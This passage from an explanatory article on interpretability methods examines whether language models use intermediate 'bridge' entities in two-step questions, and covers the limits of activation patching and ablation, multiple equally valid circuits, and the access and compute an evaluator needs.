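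Pan and colleagues also go beyond the evidence in the SOCRATES study when they cite it to say that models skip the bridge entity entirely on questions with shortcuts. In that study, Yang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B represented the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which matches the higher scores on country questions. But they designed both sets of questions to exclude shortcuts, so the comparison doesn't show what happens inside a model that takes one.

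### Present but not used

Ye and colleagues found that the model contained information it did not use during memorisation, and this continued into the middle stage of training. At that stage, they could recover the bridge entity for 98.6% of the isolated facts, but the model could not yet answer two-step questions that began with those facts.

One possible reason is that the first step produces the bridge entity in a form that the second step can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that patching failed completely on unfamiliar two-step questions, and attributes this to a mismatch between the bridge entity as an output and as an input. It proposes adding training examples that map each entity to itself.

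Ye and colleagues found a better sign of reasoning by comparing the activations for the same bridge entity across different questions. These activations became more alike as the model learned to answer new questions. The researchers call this similarity necessary but not sufficient. With larger models or three-step questions, the similarity levelled off while accuracy was still rising, because the model also had to learn how to use the bridge entity.

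Ablation can also mislead about what neurons store. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model questions about capitals with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those they had taken on other questions hardly changed the lead, because these neurons were almost equally active whatever the question. The ablation showed that the model needed their signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about any particular capital.

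In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Patching in the activations of 12 neurons from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made the model begin its answer with the bridge entity (Simba in this example) in 26 of 32 cases across three models. Patching random neurons never did this. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption. The experiment shows that these neurons can make the model say "Simba", but not that the model normally uses Simba to reach Scar.

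*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) comes closer to the ideal test. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, and the model in this study had to follow chains of ten facts. When the researchers patched in a different intermediate entity, the final answer changed to match the new chain in 79% to 97% of cases. When they patched in the same entity from a different context, the answer stayed the same in over 99% of cases, so disruption from the patching itself can't explain the changes. This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate entities, although it comes from a single checkpoint of a model with an unusual design.

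### Several explanations for one behaviour

Researchers often summarise such findings as a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the task. Two circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well and may imply different algorithms.

The logical function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods always give the same final result, but their intermediate results can differ. For example, when both inputs are true, "at least one" is true and "the first without the second" is false.

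In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit of what its neurons computed. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs, much as in activation patching, and both passed perfectly.

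Even a perfect patching result may therefore fail to identify the algorithm. XOR is an extreme case, though, because its four possible inputs offer few chances to rule out an explanation. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer valid explanations. But the number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

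Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found multiple circuits in a real language model, GPT-2, for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all connections outside it switched off.

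The circuits may be more similar than their small overlap suggests. Two random sets of this size would share about 46 connections, roughly half of the 96 observed. When Chen and colleagues kept only the connections that many circuits had in common, 11 were enough for over 90% accuracy. They could find good circuits that avoided the three most important connections, but only by treating two word orders as separate tasks. For the combined task, the circuits seem to share a small core and differ in the rest.

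Some differences between circuits don't matter for ruling out a shortcut. In the Dallas example, two circuits could use different neurons but both go through Texas, so an evaluator wouldn't need to choose between them. The result of Méloux and colleagues is more serious because their explanations differ in the intermediate steps.

### Narrowing the candidates

Agreement between independent methods can rule out many of these explanations, and the Dallas example has some support of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues traced learned features, which are activation patterns that a separately trained network extracts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, worked directly with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found small groups of neurons that carry out the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

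Agreement between methods doesn't help much unless their errors are independent. Suppose three tests each have a 20% chance of wrongly indicating two-step reasoning. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If their errors have the same cause, all three could be wrong 20% of the time.

All the methods also have to agree. Biran and colleagues used three methods to check whether information passed from the song title to the end of the question, and detected this in 71% to 97% of cases. But they counted a case if any one method detected it, which makes detection more likely and does little to exclude false alarms.

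Repeating an experiment with several random seeds shows whether training tends to produce the same mechanism. In Liao and Liang's experiments, it often didn't, even though every model scored nearly perfectly. Even if the seeds agree, that doesn't prove what one particular checkpoint does. An evaluator can still vary the wording of the questions and the method of analysis. Varying the method matters because evidence about circuits can change between equally defensible methods, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports.

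### What an evaluator needs

All these tests require access to the model's activations, and most require the ability to change them. Anyone with enough computing power can run the tests on the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. For a closed model, outside evaluators need the developer to give them access or run the tests.

The evaluator also needs a specific mechanism to look for. Researchers could recognise the two permutation-tracking algorithms because they knew what each should look like from layer to layer. Without such a prediction, internal evidence can be as ambiguous as it was for the arithmetic neurons.

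The compute required depends mainly on how much of the network the evaluator searches. Biran and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layer and generated three descriptions for each. For a model with 32 layers, that is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 descriptions per question, or almost a million for 300 questions at a single checkpoint. Once the evaluator knows where the bridge entity appears, testing only that place takes far less compute. The best place differs between models and could move during training, so the full search is worth repeating at a few checkpoints.

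The neuron-tracing method that Arora and colleagues recommend needs one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find gradients) per example, while a common alternative needs ten in their setup. Neurons are also convenient for comparing checkpoints because every checkpoint already has them, while applying learned features throughout training takes extra computation.

Before interpreting any of these tests, the evaluator should check that the model can do the task. Yavuz tested each model on the single facts and then on the two-step questions. The models recalled nearly all the facts but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions as first worded. Yavuz analysed only the questions that a model got right by a clear margin. Without this check, a patch that has no effect could mean either that the model uses a shortcut or that it hasn't learned to combine the facts.

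For this check, the evaluator should include questions on which the known shortcuts fail, because a shortcut could also produce correct answers. Liao and Liang's misleading early results show the need for such questions. The late reversal in one of their runs is a reason to repeat the internal tests at later checkpoints, even if the score stays the same.
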